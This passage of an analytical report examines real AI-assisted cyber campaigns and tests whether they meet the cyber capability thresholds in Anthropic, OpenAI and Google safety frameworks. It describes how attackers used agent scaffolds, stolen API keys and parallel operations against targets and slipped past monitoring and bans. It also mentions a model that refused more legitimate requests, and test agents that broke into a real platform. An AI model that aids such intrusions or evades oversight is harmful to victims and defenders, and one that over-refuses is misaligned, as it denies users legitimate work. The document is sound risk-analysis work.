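Humans were also doing less of the work by 2026. Anthropic describes attacks that ran against several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. The Chinese-speaking group that searched for zero-days had 13 agents collecting material on a schedule without human involvement, though the material was publicly accessible.

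Anthropic added that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", pointing to the serious breaches in which a person had directed every step. That point weakens its earlier reassurance, quoted by CyberScoop, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 posed much less risk of catastrophe because it could not run operations mostly by itself. If people can do serious damage by directing a model step by step, that inability gave less protection than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic could answer that none of the breaches was a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe might still require a model that can work alone.

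### Usage rules, monitoring and bans

Developers have a separate system for ordinary misuse. They forbid it in their usage rules, train models to refuse, monitor accounts and ban users. OpenAI says many suspicious requests are ambiguous, because criminals and honest programmers both ask for help modifying code, so it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour over time. Google disables accounts and uses what it learns to improve Gemini and the filters around it. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early.

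The distinction also appears in how developers test their models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers malicious uses of coding agents under "agentic safety". In Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Such a test measures what a model is willing to do, whereas a capability test should measure what it can do when it cooperates. A misuse report might therefore show that the refusals or the monitoring failed, without showing that anyone had misjudged the model's ability. For example, a model that readily helps people break into badly defended websites but is useless against anything harder has poor safeguards and low capability.

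This is probably the soundest part of the developers' position. But ordinary enforcement is enough only if the determination was right, and enforcement has been slow. Attackers increasingly use stolen accounts, so their activity looks like the rightful owner's. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's stolen key to Claude for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month.

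A ban also does not disable what the user has already built, including malware. The Next Web describes a surveillance system in Mali that a consultant developed with Claude and that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system ran on other models on local computers, so the ban did not affect it.

The companies also do not keep the two systems entirely separate. OpenAI says its safety teams use information from banned accounts to improve their threat modelling, and Anthropic says the GTG-1002 attack informed its "cyber harm policy frameworks". Both evidently think they can use misuse cases to learn about risk as well as to decide whom to ban.

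### The argument from defence

At the end of the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic argued that it should continue to develop and release models that people can misuse in this way because the abilities that make Claude useful for attacks also make it "crucial for cyber defense". Its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the campaign. Google makes a similar case, citing Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for flaws in software, and CodeMender, which uses Gemini to fix them.

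OpenAI's version is more about timing. In its action plan, it predicted that advanced hacking ability would almost certainly spread around the world, and said the main question was whether democratic societies could turn their temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage before malicious actors caught up. OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. That is encouraging, but checking whether a text message is genuine requires much less from a model than helping a company get an intruder out of its network.

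That a model helps defenders may be a good reason to release it, but it does not show that the model lacks dangerous capability. If anything, it implies the opposite, because a model that is crucial for stopping sophisticated attacks must be fairly good at analysing them. A developer could consistently argue that its model is dangerous and still worth releasing, but it would then be defending its safeguards and its view of the benefits rather than its determination about the model's capability.

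AI can help defenders only if they use it. The owners of the firewalls in Amazon's case could have fixed their weak passwords years ago without AI. Organizations like these will probably be slow to adopt AI defences too, while the criminals who target them have already started using AI.

### Anthropic's two accounts of its own model

The difference in tone between Anthropic's documents is the hardest thing for it to explain. In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic announced "multiple firsts" and a "fundamental shift", and said that the barriers to sophisticated attacks had "dropped substantially". But it also played down the attackers' technical innovation in that report, and in the system card six weeks earlier it had stressed how much the model could not do.

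The statements within the report are compatible if the new element was how the attackers organized the work. The report is harder to reconcile with the system card, because Anthropic had said Claude Sonnet 4.5 was bad at organizing long operations. Anthropic went further in September 2026, when it wrote that AI gives other attackers "the same capabilities previously only accessible to state actors". Taken literally, that is close to one of the dangers it had described in the system card, that less sophisticated groups could carry out high-consequence attacks. In its discussion of the hacking cases, Anthropic did not explain what this meant for its earlier judgements.

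Anthropic has made this comparison for biology, if only briefly. The threat report includes five cases of scientists using Claude in ways that might support the development of biological weapons. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that older models such as Claude Opus 4 were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist such work, and that it had released more recent models with stronger safeguards. People can dispute that assessment, but it compares a specific model with a level of danger. Anthropic has not published a similar comparison for the model that GTG-1002 used.

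## Whether the documented attacks meet the thresholds as written

None of the documented attacks clearly puts a model above a capability threshold in its own developer's safety framework. Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Claude. In the break-ins known to involve OpenAI's models, Claude did most of the work, and the known attacks with Gemini fell far short of severe harm. But several attacks fit much of the developers' wording, and whether they fit all of it often depends on how one word is read.

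Whether an attack crossed a threshold depends on the framework of the company whose model the attackers used. The GTG-1002 attackers used Claude, so comparing that attack with OpenAI's High level can illustrate how demanding the level is, but it can't show that OpenAI breached its own policy. The tables below give a verdict for each comparison under a strict reading and a loose one. The strict reading takes the framework's words in their narrow technical sense and requires published evidence that they apply. The loose reading takes them in their everyday sense and gives the misuse report the benefit of the doubt.

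### GTG-1002 and Anthropic's cyber entry

The cyber entry in version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consists of a general definition and three examples. Anthropic introduced the examples with "including but not limited to" and joined them with "or", so a model would not need to match all of them.

| Wording in version 2.2 | Strict reading of GTG-1002 | Loose reading of GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
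| "Significantly enhance or automate" | Probably met: Claude did most of the hands-on work, though nobody has compared it with the group's other tools | Met: Anthropic wrote that AI agents can now do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers |
| "Sophisticated" | Not met: the tools and techniques were familiar | Met: the group coordinated attacks on many targets at once |
| "Destructive" | Not met: the group stole data, and Anthropic reported no damage to systems | Partly met: theft harms the victim, and an intruder with that access could perhaps have done damage too |
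| "Novel zero-day exploit chains" | Not shown: Claude wrote a custom exploit, but Anthropic did not report that the flaw was new | Not shown, for the same reason |
| "Complex malware" | Not met: the group relied on open-source tools | Not met: a custom exploit and a hidden account are not complex malware |
| "Extensive" intrusions | Not met: the group broke into perhaps four organizations | Met: it targeted about 30, and Claude mapped one victim's whole internal network |
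| "Hard-to-detect" intrusions | Not shown: Anthropic did not report what the victims noticed | Possibly met: Anthropic notified affected organizations, some of which may not have known |

The two readings differ most over "sophisticated", which Anthropic has used in both senses. Its report on the campaign called it a "highly sophisticated cyber espionage operation", but under the heading "Technical sophistication" described standard tools and little advanced exploit development. The operation used fairly ordinary techniques, but its organization was sophisticated. If orchestration now matters more than technical skill, as Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts, the loose reading is more useful because it reflects what makes attackers dangerous.

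Anthropic probably did not have this in mind in May 2025, though. Two of the policy's three examples describe difficult technical work. Where the policy specifies which thieves Anthropic's security must stop, it also distinguishes state hackers who use "novel attack chains" from those who do not. So the forum commenter who thought the cyber entry described more sophisticated attacks than GTG-1002 was probably right about the intention, and was right that the entry was vague.

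The word "destructive" is a bigger obstacle to claiming a match. Security professionals usually reserve it for attacks that wipe data or disable systems, and GTG-1002 was a spying operation. But this strict reading fits badly with Anthropic's third example, extensive intrusions that are hard to detect. Such intrusions are typical of spies, who want to stay hidden, whereas wiping a company's servers is usually noticed the same day. Either Anthropic meant to include espionage or it did not consider how the example fits the definition.

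Most of the evidence on detection concerns Anthropic's systems rather than the victims'. When Anthropic wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", it meant that it had noticed the suspicious use of Claude. The organization under attack may still fail to notice an attack that the company running the model can easily spot.

Two later cases fit the entry better than GTG-1002 does. The suspected Russian group GTG-20006 had AI agents rewrite malware until security products stopped detecting it, which is close to both "complex malware" and "hard-to-detect". GTG-10007 used Claude to find several unknown vulnerabilities in a security product, though Anthropic did not report that the group had chained them together. These cases date from December 2025 or later, so some of the activity may fall under later versions of the policy. They are still unlikely to be crossings, because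 Anthropic's system cards suggest that it had no formal cyber threshold. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 listed chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment under its RSP evaluations and reported cyber tests separately. The July card for Claude Opus 5 also kept the cyber tests apart from its threshold findings.

### The three threat models

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* provides a second set of wording to compare with the documented attacks. Each of its three threat models has a natural counterpart among them.

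| Threat model | Closest case | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| More "high-consequence attacks" by less sophisticated groups | The amateur who breached 14 companies | Not met: Claude automated most of the steps, but the attacker made no known profit and caused no known large-scale harm | Met: a breach is a serious matter for each of the 14 companies |
| "Dramatically increasing" the number of lower-consequence attacks | GTG-2002, the extortion case | Not shown: one criminal with 17 potential victims is no evidence of a dramatic rise overall | Met: one person worked at a pace that Anthropic associates with a team |
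| More of "the most advanced high-consequence attacks", or worse ones | GTG-1002 | Not met: the attackers were state hackers, but their methods were not advanced | Met: Claude helped a state group attack more targets at once |

The extortion case shows why the second threat model is difficult to test. The attack met all of Anthropic's general requirements: scouting for victims, automation and some disguised malware. But the threat model is about the total number of attacks "relative to what is currently possible", which no single case can establish. Testing it would require knowing how many such attacks criminals carried out before and after they had the model. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that even lone individuals could create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. This claim is about what an individual can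 do, so it supports the idea that the number of attacks could rise but does not show that it has.

None of the three attackers is known to have used Claude Sonnet 4.5. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 began their attacks before its release, and the amateur used Claude Opus 4.5, which has its own system card from later in November 2025. In that card, Anthropic reduced the three threat models to two and changed the wording. The first threat model now covered AI that helps "low-level groups in attacks against poorly-hardened targets" or helps "significantly parallelize the operations of elite-level actors". It no longer required the attacks to have high consequences.

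The amateur whom OALABS Research investigated fits the first half of this description almost exactly, and he used the model that the card describes. The GTG-1002 case fits the second half well, since a state group used an older Claude model to attack several targets in parallel. These are the closest comparisons in this section.

These attacks still do not contradict the determination in the card. Anthropic concluded only that the model's hacking abilities did not pose a catastrophic risk, and 14 breaches with no known profit are not a catastrophe. It had previously called the lesser threat model "ASL-3" for convenience, but dropped the label in this card. Under the old label, the amateur's attacks would have looked like proof that the model had reached ASL-3 in hacking. That would have been a misreading, because the policy attached no safeguards to the label.

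### What "substantially" rules out

Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.5 also depends on the word "substantially". It said that current models could not yet "substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophic events". In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic explained that its policy counts an event as catastrophic if it causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths "in a single incident", and that no past cyber incident had been that large.

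By this definition, no cyber catastrophe has happened so far. A report of smaller misuse cannot show that the number has risen. It could at most reveal an ability that would make a catastrophe likely, and how likely would be open to dispute. On a strict reading, Anthropic's conclusion is therefore very hard to disprove with the kind of evidence in misuse reports.

The phrase "single incident" makes the threshold even harder to meet. Suppose criminals used AI to attack two million small firms, and each attack cost $100,000. The total would be $200 billion, but if the attacks were separate incidents, none would count as catastrophic. The second threat model in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card could therefore come true in full without contradicting the conclusion Anthropic drew after considering it. A less literal reader might reasonably treat such a wave of attacks as one catastrophe, as people do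 with an epidemic.

### OpenAI's High level

Two of the documented attacks involved OpenAI models. In the breaches of 14 companies, Codex helped with research, reviewing reports and checking individual machines, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. The attacker used GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI evidently had not rated High. HackerNoob.tips' *OpenAI signals imminent cybersecurity high threshold as GPT-5.2-Codex transforms defensive security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would reach the High level "soon", for the first time. Nothing the model is known to have done for this attacker required High capability.

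VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* describes the other attack, a roughly two-month campaign against the Mexican government in which one attacker used both Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Claude Code ran about three-quarters of the remote commands, and the attacker wrote more than a thousand prompts, so it would be hard to argue that GPT-4.1 automated the operation from end to end.

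The attacks that come closest to OpenAI's wording relied mainly on Claude, so they can only serve as illustrations.

| Wording | GTG-1002 | The 14 companies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "automating end-to-end cyber operations" | Strict: not met, because people approved the main steps. Loose: met, because Claude did the work between approvals | Strict: not met, because the attacker kept giving instructions. Loose: met, because instructions as short as "recon this" were often enough |
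| OpenAI: "reasonably hardened targets" | Strict: not shown, because Anthropic did not describe the defences. Loose: probably met, because the targets included large technology companies | Strict: not met, because Claude exploited flaws that were already public. Loose: unclear, because other defences may have been better |
| OpenAI: "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Strict: not shown, because the flaws may not have been new. Loose: met, because Claude found a flaw in a live system and exploited it | Strict: not met, because others had discovered the flaws. Loose: met, because Claude found vulnerable systems and wrote the exploits |
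| Google: "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Strict: not met, because the known harm was limited. Loose: unclear, because nobody has estimated what such a model adds to the risk | Strict: not met, because the known harm was small. Loose: unclear, for the same reason as GTG-1002 |

The first row depends on how much human involvement "end-to-end" allows. OpenAI's wording gives some support to the loose reading, which allows more. One of its two descriptions of Critical capability includes the words "without human intervention", but its description of High does not. OpenAI also has a separate research category, Long-range Autonomy, for models that can carry out a long attack "without being directed by a human". That category would be largely redundant for cyberattacks if High already required this.

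But some kinds of human involvement must disqualify an operation from being "end-to-end". A reasonable test is whether the operation would have worked without the people. Approving good work does not make an operation less automated, but people who have to catch passwords the AI made up are doing part of the work. GTG-1002's operators did both, and Anthropic has not published how often their corrections mattered.

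The word "hardened" causes the most trouble in practice because so many real victims' systems are not hardened. OpenAI wrote in its action plan that attackers benefit from aging systems and inconsistent patching, and that "even capable mid-tier systems can provide meaningful operational advantage". A model could therefore help criminals do a lot of harm without meeting the first description of High. Hardening can make a large difference even within a single attack. In Amazon's firewall case, the attacker usually failed against targets that had installed their updates.

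OpenAI has not defined "reasonably hardened" in the threshold, but a remark from December 2025 gives some idea of what it expects from a defended network. Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says* summarizes an Axios interview about models that can work long enough to attempt brute-force attacks, which try very many possibilities. OpenAI said that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily", which implies that someone is monitoring the network and that its software is up to date. Few misuse reports describe the victims in enough detail to tell whether they met both conditions.

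OpenAI's other description of High has no such requirement. It covers the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, and a flaw that lets an attacker into a real company is surely relevant to operations. This is the best textual argument that a model like the one GTG-1002 used would be High. OpenAI also worries that High models could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", so a model could pose that danger just by enabling more attacks of a familiar kind.

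The word "discovery" is ambiguous. It could mean finding a flaw that nobody knew about, or just finding that a particular company has a known one. Under the second meaning, old software could meet the threshold, which would make it useless. Vulnerability scanners have found known flaws for decades, and other tools come with ready-made exploits. The sensible solution is to apply the main clause, under which a High model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For GTG-1002, that would require comparing the model with the group's other tools, and nobody has published such a comparison.

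The campaign comes closer to meeting the looser description of High in OpenAI's later post, which covers models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions "aimed at real-world effects". Claude clearly assisted, and the operation was complex. There is little evidence on whether it was stealthy, and "real-world effects" might or might not include stolen secrets.

### Google's severe scale

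Google has not reported severe harm from any misuse of Gemini, so none of its cases shows that the model had reached Cyber Uplift Level 1. The known attacks with other models also fall far short of severe harm. If all 17 organizations in the extortion case had paid $500,000, the criminal would have collected $8.5 million. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than ten thousand times as much.

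However, Google set its threshold by expected harm, the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack by one percentage point, it would add $2 billion a year in expected harm. On a strict reading, the expected harm has to reach severe scale, and $2 billion is probably not enough. On a loose reading, a model meets the threshold if it makes attacks of severe scale noticeably more likely, and an extra percentage point a year might well count.

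Google also refers to "high impact cyber attacks", so it may not have intended thousands of small thefts to be added together. A misuse report could still matter under this threshold if it changed an estimate of how likely a severe attack was. But that estimate would have to come from somebody who knew both what the model could do and who might use it, and the damage in the report would be only one input.

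### The missing threshold for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic said in the Claude Opus 4.5 card that its policy still had no cyber threshold because it was "highly uncertain" whether a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe as the policy defines one, so it did not want to make commitments. It mentioned GTG-1002 and the extortion case, and acknowledged that it might have to reconsider its tests and safeguards if models became more autonomous.

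A developer that is unsure how large the danger is can fairly decline to promise particular safeguards, but it has less reason not to name a result that would cause concern. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews new models, accepted that the risks were unclear but argued that Anthropic should choose thresholds anyway and change them as it learned more.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one of Anthropic's network challenges without special assistance. Anthropic considered these challenges the closest simulation of a real operation and wrote that their realism made "any success significant". The model also solved an average of 82% of the Cybench puzzles Anthropic used, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described the improvement as "within expectation" and did not specify what score would have changed its conclusion. thezvi asked, "What would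 be a worrying result if this isn't one?" The American and British government AI testing institutes also examined the model before its release, but Anthropic left their cyber findings out of the system card.

Another critic agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.5 was very likely below any relevant cyber threshold, but found the published evidence weak. Most of the cyber tests were close to saturated, meaning the model did so well that they could no longer show the limits of its abilities. The critic's confidence rested mainly on other grounds, including the assumption that the model was not a big leap from earlier ones and independent measurements of how long a task models could complete. The critic would have been much less sure from the system card alone, and suggested that Anthropic set a threshold, explain how it reached its judgement, or at least admit that it was guessing. The critic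 still thought Anthropic was probably doing a better job of evaluating its models than other companies were.

This complaint is more careful than the claim that GTG-1002 proved Anthropic wrong, because a judgement can be correct and still be poorly supported. But both have the same underlying problem, because two people who agree that a model is "below the threshold" may mean different thresholds if nobody has written one down.

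Anthropic's policy shows that a threshold can be more concrete without being numerical. Its lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also contains the word "significantly", but it specifies that the model would help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. A similar cyber threshold might cover a model that lets someone with no security training break into a company that installs its updates promptly. The logs from the 14 breaches would provide much of the evidence needed to test whether a model met that threshold, since they record which model the attacker used, what he asked for and which flaws Claude exploited. An investigator would mainly need to find out how long fixes for those flaws had been available.

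## How much an attack reveals about the capability of the model used

Even if a developer's cyber threshold were perfectly clear, a successful attack would not directly show that the developer's model had crossed it. The outcome also depends on the scaffold, the people running the operation and the victim's defences, and a misuse report normally describes the combined result.

### Separating the model from everything else

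The clearest difference between models appeared in an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a cyber range that imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit bureau. Each model had a command line and standard hacking tools. Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for passwords, concluded that its environment was too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scanned the network, identified a web application with a well-known flaw and wrote code to exploit it without looking anything up. It then found login keys on the web server and used them to reach the databases behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts.

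Anthropic also gave the older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the Incalmo attack toolkit. Using the toolkit, it took over the web server with a single instruction, found 48 sets of database credentials and copied the data from all 48 databases. In the run Anthropic describes for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model copied at least two database files. An investigator who saw only the stolen files could easily conclude that the older model was the better hacker, but the toolkit had supplied the exploit.

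GTG-1002's scaffold also gave Claude a lot of help. According to Anthropic, it provided separate connections for running commands on dedicated attack machines, controlling a browser, analysing code, testing for flaws and confirming that an exploit had worked, and it adapted its next requests to what Claude had found. Anthropic does not say whether the scaffold included ready-made exploits, as Incalmo did. In Anthropic's example, Claude wrote its own exploit code, so the scaffold can't account for all of the capability shown in the attack.

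The case of the amateur who breached 14 companies shows the models' own contribution more clearly than GTG-1002, which had skilled operators and a custom scaffold. The amateur knew little and ran Claude Code and Codex without any elaborate scaffold of his own, so most of the skill must have come from the models. However, the models exploited flaws that were already public, and GTG-1002 had more impressive targets. An amateur breaking into a hardened target with an ordinary coding agent would be much stronger evidence than either case, but no public misuse report clearly describes one. OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 (mentioned in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*). They had no attacker to help them, but the incident was not misuse.

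Anthropic's simulation of the Equifax breach used the same published flaw that the real company had left unpatched. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's argument that fast, competent agents make it more urgent to patch software promptly, and predicts that automatic exploitation will be "a major change in cybersecurity". However, the simulation had no active defenders.

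### Why a share of the time is not a share of the difficulty

In Anthropic's timed example of a GTG-1002 break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Claude therefore accounted for about 96–97% of the working time, but not necessarily the same share of the difficult work.

Claude spent those hours on work ranging from scanning the target to writing exploit code. Some of this takes skill, but scanning a large network can take anyone a long time because the software has to wait for replies. The operator spent the few minutes reviewing Claude's findings and deciding whether to attack. This could have taken five minutes whether it was a formality or required expert judgement to notice that Claude had made something up.

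For a chain of steps that must all succeed, a better measure of a step's difficulty is how often it fails. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack. Their example of a criminal takeover of a company's network has eight stages:

| Stage | Chance of success if the earlier stages succeeded |
|---|---|
| Scouting the target | 100% |
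| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Moving through the network | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Getting the data out | 85% |
| Causing damage or making money | 80% |
| All stages | 8.4% |

If an AI did all the scouting, it could save the attackers days of work without improving their odds, because scouting always succeeds in this example. An AI that made sure the malicious code ran would double the attack's overall chance of success to about 17%, even if that stage took only a minute.

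The times in Anthropic's example are better evidence of scale than of technical skill. An operator who needs ten minutes per target instead of four hours can supervise attacks on many more targets in a day. This matters for thresholds that mention automation, but the times do not show that Claude could do anything a competent hacker would find hard.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an attack should change someone's estimate of a model's capability. The numbers in this example are invented.

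Suppose that before hearing of an attack, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is above its developer's threshold. If the model is above it, the analyst would expect an attack like this with 80% probability. Write *p* for the probability of such an attack if the model is below the threshold. Once the attack has happened, the chance that the model is above the threshold is:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × *p*)

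If *p* is 40%, the answer is 0.08 ÷ 0.44, or about 18%. If *p* is 5%, it is 0.08 ÷ 0.125, or 64%. The same attack should leave one analyst still fairly confident that the model is below the threshold and persuade another that it is probably above. The starting opinion also matters:

| Chance before the attack | Chance afterwards if *p* is 40% | Chance afterwards if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 14% |
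| 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 30% | 46% | 87% |

An analyst who starts with a 10% chance that the model was above the threshold would need *p* to be below about 9% to conclude that it probably was. The dispute over GTG-1002 is therefore largely about what weaker models can do with common tools. Critics who said that existing scripts could have done much of the work were in effect arguing that *p* is high, while people who took the campaign as proof that Anthropic had misjudged its models assumed, usually without saying so, that it is low.

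The value of *p* can also change as more facts emerge. An analyst who has heard only that an AI agent broke into several large companies might reasonably set *p* at 5%. If the analyst then learns that state hackers built a special scaffold and checked the agent's work, the analyst should raise *p*, because that help would make success more likely even with a mediocre model.

A second attack may add less evidence than the first. With *p* at 40%, two independent attacks would raise the chance from 10% to about 31%. But if both succeeded because many companies fail to install updates, they are not independent, and the second mostly confirms what the first showed about companies.

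### What weaker models can do

For attacks on poorly defended companies, *p* is probably high. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that a model would reach by completing every step of a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built. They report that no model from before 2026 had done so. Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 steps and failed to finish in all 15 attempts.

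The amateur relied mainly on that same model, and GTG-1002 on an older one. If the tests were right, both attacks succeeded with models below the proposed threshold. The fact that a model helped an attacker break into an ordinary company is therefore weak evidence that it can complete the 32-step range. The strength of the evidence could be very different for a higher threshold, or for an attack that required a chain of new exploits.

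An attack also provides little evidence about the danger of the closed model used if a freely downloadable model would have served the attackers just as well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and considered it probably the most capable downloadable model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

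*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security firm Irregular, found a larger gap. GLM-5.2 showed technical depth comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's on short, well-defined tasks, but it was less reliable. It often completed the early stages of a longer attack but never finished one, while Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better. A long operation with little human help would therefore reveal more about a closed model's capability than one clever exploit, because GLM-5.2, the free alternative, is worse at long operations.

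These results are from mid-2026, so they can't settle the question of what GTG-1002 could have done in September 2025 without Claude. Answering that question would require running the best downloadable models of the time on similar targets with a similar scaffold.

### The attacks that get reported

Public reports, like Anthropic's collection of its most notable cases, are a selection of successes and near-successes. A success selected this way is weaker evidence of the model's capability than it appears, because attackers using even a mediocre model will eventually succeed if they try enough times.

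Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has an 8% chance of producing a notable attack if the model is above the threshold and a 1% chance if it is below. With one attempt, a notable attack is eight times as likely with the more capable model. With 30 attempts, the chance of at least one is about 92% with the more capable model and 26% with the weaker one, so the ratio falls to 3.5. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. If each had made one such attempt, at least one notable attack would be practically certain with either model, so knowing only that one occurred would reveal almost nothing about which model the attackers had.

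Reports can avoid this problem by counting failed attacks too. Anthropic roughly did this for GTG-1002 by giving the number of targets as well as the number of break-ins. Its study of the 832 accounts covers a broader sample than its case reports, but includes only accounts that its automated safeguards or investigators had caught. Anthropic has since used the findings to improve its detection of the most dangerous users, so if it reports more of them in future, better detection could be part of the reason.

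Reports can also make AI look less dangerous than it is, because they leave out misuse that nobody detected. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the activity went on for so long. A group that used Claude briefly for one difficult task might escape notice, and so might one that ran a downloadable model on its own computers. The reports could be missing the most capable misuse because whatever made it effective also kept it from being detected.

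Each developer also sees mainly the misuse of its own model, but Anthropic wrote that the GTG-1002 case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". If that is right, the attackers could have used another company's model. The campaign would then be more worrying as a sign of what AI in general can do, but weaker evidence about whether Anthropic had misjudged Claude.

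### How tests can underestimate a model

The tests that developers rely on have the opposite weakness, because a model may fail them for lack of time, attempts or tools. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the 32-step corporate range and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computation a model could use brought a roughly equal improvement, with no sign of levelling off. Moving from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved results by up to 59%. A test that stops at 100 million tokens measures only what the model can do with that much computation, and an attacker using somebody else's account may use more because they aren't paying for it.

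Small numbers of attempts also make success rates uncertain. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5's chance of completing the corporate range as below 5%, based on its 15 failures. But a model with a 5% chance of success would fail 15 times in a row about 46% of the time. Even a model with an 18% chance would do so about 5% of the time, so 15 failures don't clearly rule out a rate that high.

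Their proposed rule also gives less protection against chance than they intend. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that a single lucky run can't decide the matter, but with the kind of interval they chose, one success is enough to meet that requirement.

A weak scaffold can hold a model back too, as Claude Sonnet 3.5's failure without Incalmo showed.

### What Irregular found in mid-2026

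Irregular avoided some of these problems when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes a new set of 197 challenges on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. Irregular tried several scaffolds and reported success rates for the best one. OpenAI's protections against cyber misuse were off, so the results show what the model could do rather than what ordinary customers could get from it.

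GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges. It found a zero-day in a widely used database system that let someone with a read-only account run commands on the server. Irregular estimated that this work would take an experienced specialist several days. The model found another zero-day in current phones from a major manufacturer. In a third case, it found a bug fix that programmers had added to a project's public code 55 minutes before the test began. It identified the installed version as still vulnerable and produced a working exploit within five hours of the fix. The project's users did not get the fix in a regular release until four days later.

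The model was less reliable on long operations. It solved 7 of 11 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate over all attempts was 28%. If Irregular made the same number of attempts at each scenario, the model succeeded about 44% of the time on the seven it could solve. The average matters more than the 7 of 11 to an attacker who expects to be caught after the first failure, and less to one who can keep trying unnoticed. Irregular concluded that the model still had clear limitations against hardened targets and in coordinating an operation, and was still unreliable at carrying out many types of operation from start to finish.

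Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had a similar weakness. Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, published in July, found that the model solved at least 75% of the short tasks but completed only one of the long scenarios. Irregular thought the model would help skilled specialists a good deal and amateurs much less, and that it did not "materially alter the cyber threat landscape". That conclusion goes beyond the tests, since Irregular cautioned that the results did not measure how well the model would work in real attacks.

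Irregular found that models were good at difficult techniques but bad at long operations, while Anthropic's misuse reports describe attackers whose AI agents ran long operations with familiar techniques. Both can be correct, because GTG-1002's scaffold and operators did some of the coordination that a model in the tests had to do alone. Real targets may also require fewer steps than the test scenarios. An attack with that much help does not disprove that a model is bad at working alone, but it does suggest that attackers can often work around this weakness, so the weakness is less reassuring.

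### Using incidents to estimate risk

Some researchers want to replace arguments about single cases with risk models that incidents could help to correct. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate how AI changes the number of attacks, which they call volume uplift:

volume uplift = (attempts × attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts × attackers, without AI)

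Barrett and colleagues estimate the largest increases for phishing by the least skilled attackers and for data breaches by slightly more capable ones. They predict that AI will reduce the number of espionage attacks by the most capable states. GTG-1002 doesn't refute this prediction, because one campaign can't show whether states are launching more attacks overall. They also estimate target uplift, the extent to which AI lets attackers move from small victims to larger and better-defended ones. Incident reports could help measure target uplift if they described an attacker's earlier victims, but they rarely do.

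Anterola and colleagues go on to estimate the damage in dollars. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

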